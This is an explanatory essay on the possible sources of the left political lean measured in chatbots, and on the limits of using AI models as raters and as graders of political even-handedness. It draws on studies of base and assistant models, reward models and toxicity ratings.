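Rater bias could explain the left lean that researchers often measure in chatbots, because many rater pools also lean left. The lean could also come from the text a model learns from or the rules its developer writes. Comparing the base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the assistant its developer trains from it helps narrow down the cause.

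In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put 46 policy questions from a large American election survey to about 40 assistant models and placed their answers on the same scale as those of 60,000 voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side of the scale, on which strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

They then compared base and assistant versions of three models. Most of the base models' scores were near the political centre, and the assistant versions were close to strong Democrats. The table shows how far left each model moved on questions from two years of the survey.

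| Model | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that assistant training introduces the lean or greatly strengthens it. That is consistent with rater bias, but this training usually combines raters' preferences with example answers and the company's rules about what to refuse, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

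It also doesn't rule out the training text as the source of the left lean. The base models scored near the centre because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but that mix could have more than one cause. After further training, the models answered about as consistently as strongly partisan voters. The text may already have contained a left-leaning pattern that the base models followed only erratically when they had to choose between "support" and "oppose". Training them to answer consistently could have brought out that pattern without any influence from liberal raters.

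Some evidence suggests that company decisions affect a model's political leaning. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were the most conservative on average. If xAI hires similar raters to its competitors, the difference must come from something else, such as its rules or choice of data. But this is a guess, because companies don't publish their raters' politics.

A left lean might also appear when raters aren't expressing political preferences. *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found a left lean in reward models trained on data about truthfulness. That lean would be hard to attribute to raters rewarding answers they agree with, though the people who wrote or selected the true and false statements could still have influenced it.

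### Forced choices and open answers

The way researchers ask questions can produce part of a model's measured lean. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 unfinished sentences, most of them on political, historical or scientific subjects. The base model often took a partisan side when completing the political ones, though not always the same side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster, but called abortion access a right. The assistant version gave balanced answers to all the political prompts, typically listing arguments or describing the policy neutrally.

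Tam argues that many tests show a left lean because they force the model to agree or disagree. A model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one, and it happens to pick answers the test counts as progressive. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, since Aldahoul and colleagues required one-word answers. It also fits the Washington Post's test of ChatGPT, in which the share of one-sided answers fell when a critic removed the 30-word limit.

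The format can't explain everything, because both Republicans and Democrats in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw a left slant in most models' written answers. Tam's study is also limited to one small model from 2024, and other companies may train their models differently.

Tam's results suggest that assistant training taught Llama a balanced style more than a party's views. Written company rules could easily have taught that style, but so could raters, since people of both parties prefer answers they see as unslanted. A liberal majority of raters that rewarded liberal arguments would be less likely to produce a model that lists both sides.

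The balance may be fragile. Tam used a direction in the model's internal activity that separates tweets by Democratic members of Congress from tweets by Republicans. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores along this direction spanned 1.75, compared with 0.40 for the assistant's. When Tam strengthened internal features associated with partisan rhetoric, the base model's text became more partisan while the assistant's stayed balanced. In Tam's earlier work, however, pushing the assistant along the whole direction did make it partisan. Training had apparently stopped the model from using its knowledge of partisan arguments but had not removed it. A user who reveals their politics during a long conversation might lead the model to use some of that knowledge again, although Tam did not test this.

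### Whose opinions reward models favour

Reward models show more directly what preference training rewards, because researchers can read their scores before those scores affect a chatbot. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models survey questions paired with each possible answer and turned the scores into percentages. A model that scored "agree" much higher than "disagree", for example, might count as 90% "agree". Elle compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

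The seven reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and groups with more extreme political views less well. The order of the groups was similar from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 among political parties.

One would not expect this pattern if reward models simply reflected the opinions of educated, liberal crowd workers. But the method may favour some groups for reasons unrelated to their opinions. A reward model that gives all answers similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which will resemble any group whose members are divided. Strong liberals tend to agree with one another, as do strong conservatives, so such a model would match both groups badly even if it had no political lean. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, and current commercial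 reward models may behave differently.

Neither the reward models nor the comparisons of base and assistant models can show how much of the left lean comes from raters. A convincing test would train two copies of the same base model, one on ratings from real Democrats and the other on ratings from real Republicans, with the same example answers and rules, and then have both parties judge the political slant of the results. Ali and colleagues used real raters but did not measure political slant. Törnberg and colleagues measured it, but with simulated raters.

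### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models to rate answers, so a model that has learned its raters' biases could pass them on to the next model. But AI raters are much less noisy than human raters.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested whether AI models can predict a group's average judgement. They took 120 online comments, each judged for toxicity by at least 50 members of the relevant group, and asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call a comment toxic. A single AI estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

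An AI estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to match the average of three to five answers, though. Suppose 60% of women consider a comment toxic. Each woman can only answer yes or no, so the average of five answers typically misses the true figure by 22 percentage points, and the average of three by 28. An AI estimate could be off by that much and still do as well. Hiring 50 women would reduce the typical miss to 7 points, but asking the same AI model 50 times would help very little, because most of its error is bias.

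The AI estimates also got worse for smaller and more narrowly defined groups. In the DICES chatbot conversations, the error was larger for Black raters than for White raters, and it grew as the researchers combined traits such as race, gender and education. Amin and colleagues found that people predicted how men's and non-binary people's judgements differed from comment to comment significantly better than most AI models did. An AI rater could therefore be accurate about the public as a whole but miss harms that mainly a small religious group would notice. Amin and colleagues did not test political or religious groups, and they warn against assuming the results apply to political orientation or cultural values.

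An older study, *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), found the same weakness in predicting disagreement. GPT-4 rated the DICES-350 conversations for safety, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of 112 human raters. The correlation was 0.51 for the median human rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. But when GPT-4 was asked whether White raters or raters of another race would find a conversation less safe, its predictions were no better than chance.

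The study could not establish whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups of raters more than others, because the groups were too small. For Latina women, for example, a random set of raters of the same size could have produced a correlation between 0.44 and 0.64. DICES doesn't record raters' politics or religion, so the study couldn't examine either.

GPT-4 was more lenient than the crowd about advice and stricter about prejudice. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people rated safe, and 15 of those involved a biased statement or a neutral reply to a hateful one. A chatbot trained on GPT-4's ratings could learn both the leniency and the strictness.

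Models newer than GPT-4 may predict group differences better, but that wouldn't settle whose standard an AI rater should apply. Amin and colleagues found that models were sometimes less accurate when they reasoned before answering, apparently because they applied a general definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

### Grading political even-handedness with AI

These weaknesses matter when a company uses an AI model to test whether its chatbot treats political sides equally. Suppose the chatbot writes one essay in favour of gun control and one against it, and a balanced crowd would rate the quality of the essay in favour half a point higher. An AI grader biased by half a point towards essays against gun control would give both the same score, making the chatbot look even-handed. The same amount of bias in the other direction would double the gap to a full point.

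A political lean is most likely to go undetected when the chatbot and the grader share it. Suppose both come from the same company, and training has led both to treat the same position as politically neutral. If that position were slightly to the left of what the public considers neutral, the grader would rate the chatbot's slightly left-leaning answers as neutral, and testing with more questions would not reveal the lean.

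Using graders from several companies may not remove the bias either. When Amin and colleagues averaged toxicity estimates from different model families, the error fell only modestly, which suggests that the models shared some mistakes. Adding a definition, a rating scale and examples to the grader's instructions changed one model's bias substantially and could even reverse its direction. A company could therefore make the same chatbot look more or less even-handed by rewording those instructions.

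The most direct check is to have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a sample of the same answers and compare each party's scores with the grader's. The company would also need to report each party's agreement with the grader separately, because an overall agreement of 85% could combine 95% for Democrats with 75% for Republicans.
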